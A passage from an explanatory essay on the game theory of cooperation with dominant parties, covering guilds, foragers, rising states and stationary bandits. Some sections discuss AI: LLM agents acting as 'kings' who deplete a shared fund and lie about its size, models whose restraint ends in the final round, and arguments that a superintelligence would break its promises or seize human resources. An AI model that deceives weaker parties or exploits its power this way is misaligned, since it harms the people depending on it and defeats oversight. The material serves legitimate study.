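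It also matters whether outsiders can see who pays whom. In the example of the firm and its two suppliers, if δ is 2/3, the suppliers can now keep $3 each per round and leave the firm $4. The firm might offer to drop one supplier and deal only with the other. If the favoured supplier accepts a deal that gives the firm at least $4 that round, everyone then returns permanently to the division in which suppliers get nothing. The supplier would get at most $6 once, which is worth less to it than $3 in every round, so it refuses. If the deal would give the firm less than $4, everyone goes back to the old terms afterwards, so the firm has nothing to gain.

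This arrangement collapses if the firm can pay in secret. The firm can give the favoured supplier the whole $10 in the first round and keep everything from then on. Averaged over time, the supplier gets $3.33 per round instead of $3, and the firm gets $6.67 instead of $4. The other supplier cannot see how they divided the money, so it cannot tailor its response to the division. Ali and Liu show that the firm then captures the entire gain, however patient the parties are.

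The same pattern appears in a model of a labour market. When everyone can see past wages, patient workers can keep pay high by turning down firms that try to poach them, but patient firms can also keep pay low by agreeing not to poach. Neither scheme is possible when wages are secret. Public wages can therefore help workers when they are plentiful and would otherwise undercut each other, and can help employers when workers are scarce. All of these results assume that everyone can see which group broke an agreement and expects the same consequences.

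### How merchant guilds restrained rulers

Medieval merchants who traded abroad needed protection from people much stronger than themselves. In or shortly before 1241, a Flemish merchant in Boston, England, accused a local trader of not repaying a loan. English merchants responded by breaking into the Flemings' lodgings, beating them and stealing their goods. A ruler could promise to prevent such attacks, but once the merchants had arrived, he could save money by leaving them unprotected, or take their goods himself. Merchants could seldom send an army, so their main way to put pressure on him was to stay away.

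Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argue that merchant guilds made this weapon effective. To illustrate their model, suppose that *n* merchants bring a city trade worth *n*(200 − *n*) marks a year. Trade peaks at 10,000 marks a year with 100 merchants, because any more would get in one another's way. The ruler collects a tenth of this in tax and spends half of the tax on protection, so he clears 500 marks a year. If δ is 0.6, he can expect 1.5 more years after this one.

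The ruler saves 5 marks by not protecting one of the 100 merchants. That merchant never comes back, but the other 99 take over nearly all of his business and still bring trade worth 9,999 marks. The ruler loses only 0.05 marks a year, or 0.075 in total. The ruler gains by cheating even though the merchant carries out his threat to stay away.

Separate boycotts work when there are few merchants, because each merchant is then harder to replace. With these figures, they can protect up to 50 merchants, who bring trade worth 7,500 marks. To protect all 100, at least nine merchants would have to stay away whenever the ruler cheated one of them. With 10,000 merchants who each did a hundredth as much business, it would take 82. A victim's circle of friends does not grow just because the city attracts more traders, so word of mouth protects merchants less as their numbers rise. In the model itself,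 where each merchant is a vanishingly small part of the total, such boycotts would not deter the ruler, however patient he was.

If all 100 merchants leave whenever the ruler cheats any of them, he stands to lose 750 marks, more than the 500 he would save by cheating all of them at once. The guild's first task was therefore to find out about abuses and tell the merchants when to stop trading.

But merchants may not obey an embargo. Once most of them have left, the few who remain are valuable to the ruler, so he has good reason to treat them well. In the example, 50 merchants could safely resume trading with him during the embargo. He would then lose only 125 marks a year, or 187.5 in total, so cheating everyone would be worth it to him, and the merchants who broke the embargo would profit from the abuse of their colleagues.

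According to Greif's later chapter *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, guilds got merchants to follow their decisions by giving them something to lose at home. A local guild usually had exclusive rights to retail trade in its town, and its members were exempt from tolls. It could expel anyone who ignored its decisions. Flemish rules of 1240 barred a merchant who did so from selling, lodging, eating or shipping his cloth with the others, and fined anyone who broke this ban.

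The German merchants' association in Bruges, the Kontor, lacked such powers. Any German merchant in the city could join, but the Kontor had no authority over merchants in their home towns. In 1280 the Germans and most other foreign traders responded to abuses by moving their business to nearby Aardenburg. They returned two years later under a new agreement. Bruges then respected the rights of the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but went on mistreating the Germans.

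The German towns meanwhile learned to discipline one another. When they imposed an embargo on Norway in 1284 after an attack on a German ship, Bremen refused to take part, and the other towns shut its merchants out of every Kontor. In 1307 the Germans boycotted Bruges again, this time alone, and after two years the city accepted their terms and kept them. During another embargo in 1358, Bruges tried to tempt Cologne with trading privileges, but Cologne refused, and Bruges came to terms in 1360. By then the towns had formed the Hansa, a league that threatened to permanently exclude any member that broke an embargo.

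Greif thinks this history supports the model, since the Germans were treated better as they became better organised. The comparison with the Italians and Spaniards is especially useful because they traded in the same city at the same time. But a few episodes cannot show how much of the improvement came from the threat of embargo, and the Germans' trade may also have become more important to Bruges.

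Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, question whether merchants needed a guild for the reason the model gives. The model assumes that a ruler who neglects one merchant out of 100 saves a hundredth of his total spending on protection. If he saves only the extra cost of the hundredth merchant, he saves 0.05 marks in the example above and loses 0.075, so separate boycotts are enough to deter him. They accept, however, that the original conclusion holds if the ruler gains by seizing merchants' goods, as the ruler of Tabriz seized those of the Genoese in 1340.

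Von der Fehr and Harbord also argue that guilds did not have to force members to obey an embargo. In the historical cases, merchants usually stayed away only until the city paid compensation. Von der Fehr and Harbord show that when the merchants' strategy includes such a demand, each has a selfish reason to keep to the embargo, and the guild only has to collect and spread information. But the towns evidently did not always rely on self-interest, since in 1284 they posted ships in the Danish straits to stop Germans from smuggling food to Norway.

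### Whom the guilds left out

A guild protected only its members, so a ruler had little to fear from it if he robbed a foreigner who belonged to no guild. Von der Fehr and Harbord argue that a guild had to limit its membership and punish a city only for cheating members, because otherwise trade would have grown past the point where everyone's visits were worth protecting.

Guilds also protected their members partly by excluding outsiders. Exclusive trading rights at home were an effective way to keep members loyal because they made membership profitable, partly by preventing others from competing. Greif notes that guilds admitted new members and that some English guilds accepted merchants from other towns, but entrants had to pay a fee. Townspeople who could not join may have faced higher prices or lost the chance to trade.

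Historians have long suspected that guilds served mainly as cartels. Greif objects that powerful rulers would hardly have helped foreign merchants form cartels against them, so the rulers must have expected trade to grow. But von der Fehr and Harbord report Roberta Dessi and Sheilagh Ogilvie's alternative explanation that merchants and rulers colluded to restrict trade and shared the profits at everyone else's expense. A ruler's support for a guild shows that he expected to gain from it, but doesn't show that his subjects gained too. Guilds may well have both protected merchants and restricted trade, since merchants who could withhold trade could use that power to demand safety or privileges. After the middle of the fourteenth century, the Hansa's disputes seem to have been mostly about privileges.

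An embargo could also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. The one against Norway cut off grain and other food, and a chronicler wrote that it caused a famine that forced the Norwegians to give in. The people who went hungry were probably not the men who had plundered the ship.

### Foragers who restrain would-be rulers

Merchants could threaten to leave a ruler, but members of a small band may be able to stop anyone from becoming one. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm made this argument about small bands in a 1993 article and in his book *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999). Many mobile foragers have no chief who can give orders. Boehm thought that they still want to dominate others but resent being dominated even more, so the rest of the group unites against anyone who tries. He called the result a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the weaker members jointly dominate the strong.

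The group usually starts with measures that take little effort, such as criticism, ridicule and ignoring a bully's orders. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, the anthropologist Richard Lee found that people disparaged even a fine kill so that the hunter would not become arrogant. If such measures fail, a group may desert the offender, drive him out or kill him. Lee also recorded the killing of /Twi, who had himself killed others. Members of his community ambushed him, and the men shot him with poisoned arrows. After he died, men and women stabbed his body with spears. Sharing responsibility in this way made it harder for his relatives to single anyone out for revenge.

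The logic resembles the example in which parties of strength 3, 4 and 5 remove a party of strength 10. Weapons help, because someone with a poisoned arrow can kill a much stronger man. But the foragers in Boehm's account do not need to be purely self-interested. A person who confronts a bully takes a risk for everyone's benefit, and resentment or a sense of fairness may motivate people to take it.

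Other anthropologists have explained the same equality with less emphasis on coalitions. James Woodburn, who worked with the Hadza of Tanzania, pointed out in 1982 that in some foraging societies people can find food without anyone's permission, own deadly weapons and move to another camp whenever they like. A would-be ruler has little to withhold from them, and they can avoid a fight by leaving. Boehm's evidence does not easily separate these explanations, since people who can leave or kill a bully on their own are also well placed to unite against him.

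Critics have also disputed how far back his account applies. David Graeber and David Wengrow, in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), agreed with him that foragers think about politics and choose how to live, but objected to his claim that nearly all of them made the same choice for most of human history. In 2022 Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued that early human societies were probably more varied, and that some were settled and unequal. The foragers anthropologists studied in the twentieth century often lived on land that farmers did not want, so they may not be typical of earlier foragers.

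A coalition against domination, like a guild, protects those its members count as equals, and that does not always include everyone in the band. In many of the societies Boehm discussed, equality applied mainly to adult men or heads of households, who could still have authority over women and children.

### Coalitions among language models

Researchers have tested language models in many two-player games but know little about how models form coalitions. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, ran 2,400 trials in which agents based on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 divided themselves into teams. Each agent had scores for skills such as mathematics and factual knowledge. A team's value was based on the highest score among its members for each skill, minus a penalty that grew with the team's size, and members shared that value equally.

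Guo and colleagues counted a division into teams as stable if no single agent would prefer to move to another team or work alone. With ordinary instructions, 41.8% of the outcomes were stable. The share rose to 58.4% when the agents reasoned step by step, and to 73.2% when a prompt guided them through comparing possible teams. A simple matching procedure reached 52.1%.

These figures are weak evidence of whether models would protect or exclude one another. The stability test covers only moves by one agent at a time, so a division could pass it even if two agents would gain by leaving together. Members shared equally, so agents could not bargain over shares or outbid one another as in the majority game. Teams also could not take anything from outsiders. It is unclear how much, if anything, the agents could gain by forming teams. In the paper's worked example, two agents who team up get about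 0.10 each, but the paper's formula gives each about 0.30 for working alone. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

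## When one party becomes dominant

Hobbes's argument for a social contract in *Leviathan* relies on the claim that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining others who face the same danger. Everyone therefore has reason to fear everyone else and would gain from a truce. The foragers Boehm described came close to this condition, since anyone with a poisoned arrow could kill the best hunter in the band.

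Hobbes wrote that if there had been a man of irresistible power, he would have had no reason not to rule the others as he saw fit. Hume reached a similar conclusion about creatures too weak to make anyone feel their resentment. The sovereign Hobbes proposed comes close to having that kind of power, because he has overwhelming force and makes no promise to his subjects. John Locke objected in 1689 that people who fear polecats and foxes do not become safer by handing themselves over to a lion. Hobbes had argued that a ruler is only as rich and strong as his subjects, but this dependence restrains a ruler only if he needs them.

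### How much the strong party has to lose

Suppose two farmers help with each other's harvest every year, with the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Farmer A then buys a machine that lets him bring in much of his crop alone. If B stops helping, A no longer drops to 1 per year but to some higher punishment payoff, *p*. If B plays grim trigger, the threshold for A's cooperation was one half when the punishment payoff was 1. With *p* in its place, the condition becomes

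δ ≥ 1/(3 − *p*).

| A's punishment payoff | Lowest δ at which A cooperates | Later rounds A must expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 1.9 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 2 or more | none | – |

If A gets *p* per round without B's help, defecting gains him 1 once and loses him 2 − *p* in every later round. The better he does alone, the longer the game must continue to deter him. At *p* = 2 he loses nothing by defecting and is a dominant party. B would still drop to 1 without A's help and has as much reason to cooperate as before. But B can also work out that A will defect, so B stops helping, which leaves B worse off by 1 per round and A no worse off than under cooperation.

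B may be able to keep A's cooperation by accepting worse terms. Suppose *p* is 2.2, and B agrees to help every year while A helps in only 60% of years, chosen by lottery. A then averages 2.4 and B averages 1.2. Each would lose 0.2 per year if the arrangement ended, so both keep to it if δ is at least 0.83. B can offer A an average of almost 2.5 and still do better than alone. If *p* is 2.5 or more, no terms would satisfy both. If A can manage without B's help and also seize B's crop, B would be left with even less if cooperation ended, so A can demand more.

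Coalitions can lower *p* directly. The medieval ruler who lost one merchant out of 100 kept nearly all his revenue, but he would have kept none if all 100 had left. A coalition fails if the strong party can defeat or outlast all the others together, as the newcomer of strength 13 could when the other three had a combined strength of 12.

Reputation lowers *p* only if A, the strong party, can do without B because he has other partners. If A would replace B with C, C may hear how he behaved and refuse to help him too. But if A relies on his machine instead, he doesn't need help from anyone who hears about his behaviour.

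Contracts reduce the 3 that A gets by defecting and leave *p* unchanged. If A had to pay at least 1 for defecting, he would gain nothing by it even if *p* were 2, but someone has to be able to collect the payment. A deposit that A handed over while he was still weak may work, provided he cannot take it back later.

### When one party expects to become stronger

The prospect of one party becoming dominant can prevent cooperation even before that party gains power. War destroys lives and property, so there is usually some peaceful division that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason states sometimes fail to agree on one, the political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is that a rising state cannot bind itself not to demand more once it is stronger.

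Suppose two states divide 1 unit of revenue in every round, and δ is 0.9. If they fight now, each can expect 0.4 per round forever, and the rest is lost. From the next round on, however, the rising state will be strong enough to hold the declining one to 0.2 per round. Fighting now is worth 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4 to the declining state. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole unit today and 0.2 in each later round, for a total of

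1 + 0.9 × 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2.8.

So the declining state fights, although a permanent split of 0.45 for itself and 0.55 for the rising state would leave both better off. The rising state might sincerely offer that split today, but from tomorrow on it would gain by cutting its rival's share to 0.2, and nobody could stop it. The prospect of worse terms is enough to make the declining state fight, even if neither state misjudges the other and the declining state doesn't fear an attack.

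Patience makes this problem worse, although it helps cooperation in most repeated games. If δ were 0.5, fighting would be worth 0.8 and peace would be worth up to 1.2, so the declining state would accept its decline. With the other figures unchanged, it fights if δ is above 0.75.

The speed of the change also matters. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power are dangerous because the declining party loses more than the rising party can offer in compensation. Suppose that what the declining state could secure by fighting falls more gradually, from 0.4 per round to 0.34, then 0.27 and finally 0.2. The rising state can then keep the peace by giving it 0.94, 0.97 and 0.90 in the first three rounds. Each amount is within the 1 unit available and, added to what the declining state can expect later, equals the value of fighting. From the fourth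 round on, the declining state still gets only 0.2 per round.

### Promises from a future superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply similar reasoning to AI in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine a young AI that does not care what people want, but that people could still shut down. It promises that if they let it grow into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, it will spend a large part of the universe's resources on a future that people would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should refuse, because the AI would not keep its promise.

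Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would be dominant because people could no longer punish it, so it would have no practical reason to give up resources for them. Only a wish to keep promises for their own sake could hold it to the deal, and they doubt it would have one. They think people evolved a distaste for cheating because natural selection could produce that more easily than a calculation of what a good reputation will be worth years later. Developers train an AI by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to improve its performance, and Yudkowsky and Soares see little chance that this process will produce the same shortcut. If it did produce some preference for keeping deals, they expect the mature AI to satisfy that preference in a strange way that does people no good.

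People often stop honouring agreements when they become much stronger than the other side. European colonists broke treaties with Native American tribes once those tribes could no longer resist, and many people who rose to power betrayed the backers they no longer needed.

The young AI might want to be bound. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a laboratory whose reckless competitor is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the laboratory's own AI. The laboratory and its AI would both gain from a binding deal. But even if the AI could bind itself, people could not tell whether it had done so or was lying or mistaken about what it would later want.

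Yudkowsky and Soares compare people in this position to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. The buyer should accept only if the car has more than an 80% chance of working. If dishonest sellers can recognise customers who know nothing about cars, they will offer those customers the broken ones. The AI could supply tools for inspecting its mind, but people would not know whether the tools worked.

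Programs that search for proofs of each other's cooperation avoid this difficulty because each can read the other. Yudkowsky and Soares think two superintelligences could make deals in a similar way. People could also make such deals with a young AI if they could work out how it would choose once it matured, and if they really would refuse to release one that would break its word. The obstacle is therefore that the AI cannot prove its commitment to people, even though it may be able to bind itself. Fearon described a different obstacle, in which a rising state cannot bind itself even if everyone knows exactly what it wants.

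An agent will almost certainly break a promise it would gain by breaking if it needs nobody, fears nobody, has not bound itself and does not value keeping its word. But a future AI may not fit that description, and people could make a different kind of deal with it. The AI could do its part first, such as useful research, while people can still shut it down, and they could give it resources of its own afterwards. The AI would then have to trust people, who could build up a record of keeping such deals. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals. However, this arrangement cannot govern what an AI does after it becomes dominant, which is the situation in their example. Dividing the deal into small steps does not help either, if the last step leaves the AI with nothing more to lose.

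There might also be several superintelligences of similar strength that need one another's cooperation. If one of them broke a promise to people, it could lose the others' trust, but only if they took this as a sign of how it would treat them. Superintelligences that could read one another's minds wouldn't need such signs, because they could see that an AI keeps its promises to its equals even though it breaks them to people.

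The disagreement about honour is more about how AI training works than about game theory. Training an AI to behave honestly might give it a lasting wish to keep its word. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such habits to fail as the AI becomes far more capable, and they compare its early promise to one an adult made at age four. They also mention that some European groups mostly kept their treaties, so their historical examples do not show that strong parties always break their word. But an AI could value keeping its word without caring about the people it made promises to, in which case its promises would protect them only as far as the exact terms did.

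People may also get better at predicting what an AI will do. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is possible in principle, so how strong their argument is depends partly on how much people understand by the time they have to decide.

### Avoiding a stronger party

People who cannot defeat a bully may still be able to avoid one. Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Avoiding the Bullies*, using simulated agents that compete in pairs for a resource. Each agent can be aggressive or give way. If one is aggressive and the other gives way, the aggressive agent gets 1 and the other gets 0.4. If both give way, each gets 0.6. If two equally strong agents are both aggressive, they fight and each gets 0.

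In each pair, one agent is the visitor and the other the host, so they can follow a convention. If visitors are always aggressive and hosts always give way, nobody fights, and an agent that visits as often as it hosts averages 0.7 per meeting. Without a convention, the agents would settle on being aggressive half the time and average only 0.5. The opposite convention, in which hosts are aggressive and visitors give way, works equally well.

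Foley and colleagues then ranked the agents by strength and gave the stronger one a payoff of *f* in any fight. An agent that gives way to an aggressive opponent gets 0.4, so the strongest agent prefers to fight once *f* is above 0.4, whatever the convention requires. When agents met at random, the strongest became bullies, aggressive both as hosts and as visitors. More agents became bullies as *f* rose. In a population of twenty, the convention collapsed at about *f* = 0.7, after which the stronger half was always aggressive and the weaker half always gave way.

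When agents could learn whom to visit, by contrast, most kept to the convention however large *f* was, and bullies never made up more than about a fifth of the population. Agents learned to visit those they outranked, so the strongest agent received no visitors. This isolated it much as a boycott would, but no one had to organise it, because each agent avoided stronger hosts in its own interest. The freedom to leave helped weaker agents preserve the convention here, although Fleischmann and colleagues showed that it can also help cheats escape punishment.

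The protection is limited, because agents in this model choose whom to visit but not who visits them. A bully still gets 1 from every visit it makes, and does worse than the others only because they also gain from receiving visitors. An agent that makes one visit and receives one per round gets 1.4 under the convention, while a bully without visitors gets 1. If a visit left the host worse off than no visit at all, the weakest agents would suffer, because everyone would prefer to visit them.

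In a third version of the model, an agent's strength depended on its past earnings. Agents that cooperated well became popular and therefore strong, then turned aggressive, lost their visitors and became weak again. No agent stayed ahead in the long run, because the agents' strength came from their dealings with one another. A party that can feed and arm itself would not grow weaker if others stayed away.

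### People who play bosses and kings

Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, tested how people behave when one member of a group has more power. Four students shared a fund of $120, and each could take up to $30 from it in steps of $3. A student earned $1 for every $3 taken but only 75 cents for every $3 left in the fund, because the four split the remainder equally. Each would earn $30 if nobody took anything, but only $10 if all four took their $30.

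Some groups had four equal members who chose at the same time. In others, three members chose first, and the fourth chose after seeing what they had taken. This fourth member was either a "boss", who could take up to $30 like everyone else, or a "king", who could take everything that was left. Each group played once and anonymously, so nobody had a reputation or future dealings to protect.

Groups with a boss did not earn clearly less than groups of equals, although there were only eight groups with a boss and nine groups of equals. Groups with a king earned much less. In the 19 groups with a king, the three ordinary members each left an average of $13.41 of the $30 they could have taken, significantly less than members of groups of equals left. The king then took about $48 of the $70 still in the fund. These averages imply that the king earned about $22 and each of the others about $11,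 so all four would have earned more if nobody had taken anything. Each $3 the king took raised his earnings by 25 cents and reduced the other three members' combined earnings by $2.25.

Purely selfish players would have done even worse, with the first three taking all they could and the king taking the rest. Kings showed more restraint in another version, where the possible payoffs were the same but the first three paid their own money into the fund. Kings took an average of $0.63 in that version, compared with $18.16 beyond their own $30 in the first. A self-interested king would have treated both groups alike. Cox and colleagues attribute the difference to reciprocity, since a king may see people who give up their own money as generous and want to treat them well, but feel that he owes less to people who merely leave common money alone.

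### Language models as kings

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, adapted this experiment for language models and extended it to twelve rounds. Four copies of the same model share the fund under the same rules. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to $120, but if they leave less than $12, the fund is gone for good. When the fund is full, they can take a total of $60 every round without shrinking it. In one variant, the king also tells the others how much the fund contains and is free to lie.

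Borah ran each variant five times with each of eleven models. The table shows the number of runs, out of five, in which the fund lasted all twelve rounds.

| | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
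| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The survival rate was on average 34.5% lower with a boss than in groups of equals, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. The effect of lying is the least certain. In a statistical test on six of the models, lying did not significantly shorten the life of the fund, but it did increase the king's share. Kings played by those six models gave a false figure in 94% of rounds. The words "king" and "peasant" do not seem to explain the results, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini behaved much as before when Borah replaced them with neutral labels.

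Self-interest does not explain most of these collapses. Suppose the fund is full and the other three take $12 each, which leaves $84. A king who takes it all gets $28 once and nothing afterwards. If he takes $15 instead, he gets $22.25 and the fund is full again in the next round. The king is therefore not a dominant party as defined above, because he gets nothing once the fund is empty. He has a selfish reason to preserve it, much as a ruler does to preserve the wealth he taxes.

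Many of the models did not act on that reason. GPT-4o mini's kings took 96% of what was left in the first round, and its agents earned about $10 each over the whole game, compared with about $238 each for GPT-4o's agents under a king. In a separate test, six of the models, including GPT-4o mini, preferred a sustainable plan to taking the maximum at once in at least 92% of questions, but several of them did not follow such a plan as kings.

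GPT-4o's kings behaved more like self-interested agents who plan ahead. They took around $15 per round through the eleventh round and about $75 in the twelfth and last. One king justified its restraint in the eleventh round by the need to keep the fund going, then wrote in the last round that this no longer mattered. In the runs where o3's fund survived, its king also waited until the end to take a large share. Human readers had classed 90% of the sampled reasoning from GPT-4o's kings as concerned with the group's welfare, but the change in the last round suggests that much of their restraint was instrumental.

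Limiting how much the strongest party could take made the fund last much longer. Like the king, the boss had the advantage of moving last, but could take no more than $30. For six of the models, the fund lasted an average of 8.2 rounds under a boss and 4.5 under a king. Software enforced the limit in the experiment, but outside the experiment someone would have to be strong enough to impose it on the king.

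Each variant was run only five times, and many of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The agents also could not talk to one another, punish the king, form a coalition or leave. The experiment therefore shows how these models treat a shared resource when weaker parties lack most of their usual ways to defend themselves.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, also found signs that cooperation depends on the parties' positions and on how much of the game remains. In their study, agents based on Gemini Pro played repeated market games. The agents tended to match their rivals' choices, which kept outcomes fairly equal, but stopped when unequal positions made matching too costly. They also appeared to give less weight to others' payoffs as the last round approached. Yao and colleagues inferred this partly from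 the agents' written reasoning. Some of their prompts also explained how cooperation would benefit everyone, so the results are weak evidence of what the model would do without such encouragement.

### Stronger and weaker bargainers

One party can also come out ahead because it bargains better, even when the rules give it no extra power. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had six language models negotiate with one another. In one game, a seller offered an item that had cost it 40 to a buyer who valued it at 60, and neither knew the other's figure. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to get more than its opponents as both buyer and seller, while GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles. General ability did not reliably predict the results. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini have similar scores on general tests but differed considerably as negotiators, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was one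 of the best sellers but a poor buyer.

The opening offer strongly influenced the price. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro bargained, the rank correlation between the first offer and the final price was 0.91, where 1 would mean a higher first offer always led to a higher price. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet it was 0.78. A party may therefore gain by opening with an extreme demand, even if it cannot carry out a threat.

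The gap was especially large in Ríos and colleagues' version of the Ultimatum Game, in which the players could make several offers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had the money to divide, it kept an average of 83.35 against GPT-4.1 mini; the original version of the game divides 100. GPT-4.1 mini, the weaker model, got little even though it could have left both players with nothing by refusing to agree. In Wyse and colleagues' board game, by contrast, the stronger player often failed to use an advantage that the rules gave it.

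## Reasons a dominant party may still show restraint

A party that nobody can punish may still be worse off if it takes everything, because people stop producing when they expect to lose what they produce. Economists have used this idea to explain why conquerors often settle down and govern, and one of them argues that the same incentive would restrain a superintelligence that cared nothing for people. Another argument is that the strong should spare the weak in case they meet someone stronger.

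### Roving and stationary bandits

In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his subjects heavily, but he also suppressed bandits and defeated the army of a notorious one called White Wolf. Most of Feng's subjects apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he robbed them continually and the bandits left after robbing them. The economist Mancur Olson argues in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that they had good reason to prefer him.

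A roving bandit takes whatever he can carry, since anything he leaves will go to the next bandit. People who expect such raids produce little worth stealing. A bandit who holds a territory and keeps other thieves out can collect again next year, so he does better by taking only part of what people make and leaving them a reason to work. Olson calls him a stationary bandit, and thinks most large societies got their first governments from such men rather than from a social contract.

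Suppose a ruler's subjects would produce 100 without a tax, and each percentage point of tax lowers their output by 1. At a 90% tax they produce 10 and he gets 9, while at 20% they produce 80 and he gets 16. He gets the most at 50%, when they produce 50 and each side gets 25. At that rate he will also pay for irrigation or roads as long as each coin he spends raises output by at least two, because he receives half of the increase. Olson compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. The subjects keep much more than roving bandits would leave them, but only a quarter of what they would have without the tax.

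Olson calls the ruler's share in his subjects' output an encompassing interest. It is larger if the people in power also earn income in the same economy. McGuire and Olson (1996) prove in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* that a self-interested democratic majority takes less from everyone else than an autocrat would, and takes nothing if its share of earnings is large enough. In the example, a 50% tax reduces output from 100 to 50. A majority that earned half of all income would then get 37.5, which is 25 in tax plus half of the remaining 25. With no tax it would get 50, so it prefers not to tax.

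A ruler's restraint also depends on how long he expects to stay in power. Suppose an orchard is worth 100 and yields 8 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to rule for twenty years will leave it with its owner, but one who expects to fall in five will seize it. Olson thinks subjects therefore had a selfish reason to wish their king a long life. He thinks they also had a selfish reason to accept hereditary succession, even though the king's son was seldom the best candidate, because a king who cares what his heir will inherit looks further ahead. A ruler may promise never to confiscate anything, but he can overrule any court that might enforce the promise. His subjects therefore can't fully trust him, and they invest less than even he would like.

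*Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that Olson assumes that rulers maximise profit, which Stalin and Mao did not. Olson accepts that rulers want armies and prestige as well as luxuries, but all of these cost money, so a ruler who wants them still gains from a productive population. His argument applies less well to a ruler who would sacrifice revenue to remake society or to keep his subjects too poor to rebel.

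### A superintelligence as a stationary bandit

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) applies Olson's reasoning to a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy or steal it. Thompson asks what it would do as people's position gets worse.

At first, people can still punish a superintelligence for stealing zinc, for example by cutting its electricity or computing power. If punishing it would harm them less than tolerating the theft, they will do so, and this ordinary deterrence will lead the superintelligence to buy the zinc instead.

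Next, Thompson supposes that the superintelligence is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals elsewhere. If it takes too much, people can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory, so it may take less to keep them. This helps only if some rival would treat them better. Thompson suggests that a rival might need less zinc or be more benevolent, but he accepts that rivals might also collude. A ruler strong enough to seize everything may also be strong enough to close its borders, as East Germany did.

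In the third case, people have nowhere to go. The superintelligence can seize everything now and gain *S*, but people will then produce less, and it will get only *s* in each later year. Alternatively, it can take a moderate tax of *T* every year. Taxing is at least as good if

*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives *T* ≥ *S* − δ(*S* − *s*), and therefore

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

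If *S* is 10, *T* is 4 and *s* is 1, then 9δ must be at least 6, so δ must be at least 0.67. The superintelligence gains 6 immediately by seizing everything but loses 3 in each later year, so restraint is in its interest only if it expects at least two later years.

This is the same condition that keeps a party cooperating with a grim-trigger player, with *S* as the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, *T* as the payoff from cooperating, and *s* as the punishment payoff. Here, though, the superintelligence loses future income because the people it has robbed have less reason to produce, or fewer tools to produce with, so nobody has to organise a punishment or carry out a threat.

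Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to show restraint, because it would have no natural lifespan and could keep backups of itself. He concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people cannot punish it, they cannot leave, and it is impatient. However, an agent that could live forever may still expect to lose its territory. If a rival is likely to take over next year, the superintelligence has reason to grab what it can, like Olson's insecure ruler.

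Thompson also suggests that a dominant party might limit its own power, for example by committing to a fixed tax, so that people would dare to produce more. But people would have no court to enforce the limit, which is the problem Olson describes. If the party could bind itself in some other way, people might be unable to check that it had, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky and Soares raise about an AI's promises.

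### Payment for goods that do not exist yet

In Thompson's bleakest case, a superintelligence will get only one chance to take people's zinc, perhaps because many others want it too. The superintelligence has no reason to leave anything for next year, so it will steal any surplus people produce. But people can produce just enough for themselves and offer to make more if the superintelligence pays first.

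Suppose the superintelligence gets a payoff of 3 by ignoring people and using its time elsewhere, and 5 by trading with them. Because it has to wait for the goods, the trade is worth only 5β to it now, where β is the weight it gives to the later date. It will hand over its side of the trade first if 5β is at least 3, so β must be at least 0.6.

Thompson takes this idea from Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), a study of trade in west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, travelled inland to obtain ivory, beeswax and rubber for export from the coast. They controlled the supply of guns and could leave before anyone came after them. Villagers could neither defeat nor escape the caravans, and refusing to trade with one that had robbed them would not have stopped it from robbing them again.

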